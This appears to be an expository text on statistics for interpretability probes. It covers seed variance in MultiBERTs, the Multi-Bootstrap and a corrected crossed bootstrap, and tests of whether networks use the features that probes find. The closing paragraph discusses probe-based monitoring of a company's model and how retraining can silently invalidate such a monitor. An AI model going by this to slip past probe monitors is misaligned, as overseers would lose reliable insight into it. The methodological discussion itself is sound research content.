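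Models can behave differently even if they differ only in their training seed, the number that sets the random initial weights and the order of the training data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the seed. They then kept each network fixed and trained a small two-layer classifier on its activations, a kind of nonlinear probe, to decide which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations.

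Accuracy was about the same for every seed, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but gender bias varied. Sellam and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between the system's preference for male or female pronouns in each occupation and the actual share of men and women in it. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. Someone with a single copy of BERT could have reported either weak or strong bias, and a larger set of test sentences wouldn't have shown that the result was specific to that copy.

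Twenty-five copies of BERT trained from different seeds show what its training procedure tends to produce, but a claim about language models in general requires models with different architectures and training data. Models from one family share much of both, so five sizes of one model are far from five independent examples. With only three families, listing the three results is better than computing an error bar. The largest models are normally trained only once, so researchers should limit their claims to the model they probed.

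### Resampling seeds and prompts together

When a study has several seeds and a limited test set, its error bar should reflect both. Suppose the researcher trains a probe on each of $S$ seeds and tests all of them on the same $n$ independent prompts. The variance of the average accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{both}}^2}{S\,n}.$$

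The first term comes from some seeds giving better probes than others, the second from some prompts being harder for every seed, and the third from some prompts being hard for some seeds but easy for others. Adding prompts can't reduce the first term, and adding seeds can't reduce the second.

The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues estimates this variance by drawing seeds and test examples separately, both with replacement, and recomputing the average over that draw. The procedure is typically repeated 1,000 times. If two methods start from the same seeds, each draw is applied to both, which removes much of the noise from their difference.

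Sellam and colleagues used it to test whether extra training text with male and female pronouns swapped reduces gender bias. Continuing to train the existing 25 networks on such text lowered the bias correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Training 25 new networks on it from the start lowered the correlation to 0.19, but the further improvement wasn't significant (p = 0.132). Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005 for that improvement, and resampling only the occupations p = 0.053, so ignoring either source of variation makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

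Neuroscientists face the same problem when they sample both people and pictures. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) studies how well computational models predict which pictures produce similar brain activity. In one simulation, two models were equally good across 1,000 pictures, but each experiment used only a small sample of them. Tests that allowed only for differences between people gave false positives in up to 60% of experiments. Adding people raised this rate, because one model can do better on the sampled pictures by chance, and data from more people make that difference easier to detect.

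Schütt and colleagues also found that simply resampling both people and pictures counts the third term of the variance three times. Resampling people alone already includes it, as does resampling pictures alone, and the combined bootstrap adds it once more. If $V_S$, $V_n$ and $V_{Sn}$ are the bootstrap variances from resampling seeds, prompts and both, we can cancel the surplus, apart from small-sample factors, with

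$$V = 2(V_S + V_n) - V_{Sn}.$$

Suppose five seeds and 100 prompts give terms of 1.8, 3.0 and 1.6 squared percentage points. The true variance is their sum, 6.4, for a standard error of 2.5 points. The combined bootstrap would give 1.8 + 3.0 + 3 × 1.6 = 9.6, for a standard error of 3.1 points. With the correction, $V_S$ is 3.4 and $V_n$ is 4.6, so $V$ is 2 × (3.4 + 4.6) − 9.6 = 6.4. The surplus is often negligible with many seeds and many prompts, because the third term is divided by both numbers, so the uncorrected Multi-Bootstrap is still valid for large samples.

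Schütt and colleagues tested the corrected bootstrap on artificial brain scans generated with the image-recognition network AlexNet. They averaged the activity of nearby units into simulated voxels, chose new voxel positions for each simulated person, and added noise. They repeated the experiment 100 times and compared the actual variation in the results with the bootstrap's estimate. The corrected bootstrap was accurate with at least about 20 people and 40 pictures.

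These simulations concern similarities between pictures, not classifier accuracy, but the argument about the three terms applies to any average over two crossed factors. Few probe studies have 20 seeds, though. With three seeds, an uncorrected bootstrap over seeds underestimates their contribution to the standard error by about 18%, and the estimate is very imprecise. If every probe trains on the same prompts, the standard error also leaves out the variation between training sets.

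### Information the network doesn't use

A voxel averages over many neurons, and researchers can rarely change a person's brain activity precisely. In a neural network, they can record every unit, set it to any value and rerun the rest of the computation. This lets them test whether the network uses the information that a probe finds, which the probe's accuracy alone can't show.

Suppose two entries of an activation are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the later layers use only the first entry. A probe on the second entry is always right, but setting that entry to zero or reversing its sign has no effect on the network's output.

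*Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) tested whether four image-recognition networks, including AlexNet, rely on the units that linear probes pick out. Probes tend to pick out highly selective units, which respond much more to some classes than to others. Removing these units made the networks only slightly worse at recognising images, and in some cases no worse, which suggests that the networks did not rely on them heavily. Whether a probe picked out a unit was only weakly related to how much damage removing it did. A unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better, perhaps because setting a nearly inactive unit to zero changes little.

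This experiment removed units from image networks. A probe on a language model usually combines thousands of entries into one direction, which researchers can remove instead. In amnesic probing, they train a linear probe, remove its direction from the activations, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the property. If the network's behaviour then changes more than it does after removing random directions, the network probably used something in the removed directions. Researchers should run this test on prompts they didn't use to find the directions.

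A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so another may compensate for the one removed. In the example with two entries, if the later layers used whichever entry was larger in magnitude, removing either one alone would change nothing, even though the network relies on the pair. Separate evidence comes from adding a direction and checking whether the behaviour changes, as Jalal-Kamali did for clarifying questions.

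A company that wants to monitor its model may need only predictions. In the example, a probe on the unused entry would be a perfect monitor as long as the two entries agreed. But further training could make them disagree without changing the model's behaviour, because the later layers don't use the second entry. The company should therefore retest the probe on fresh prompts after every update to the model.
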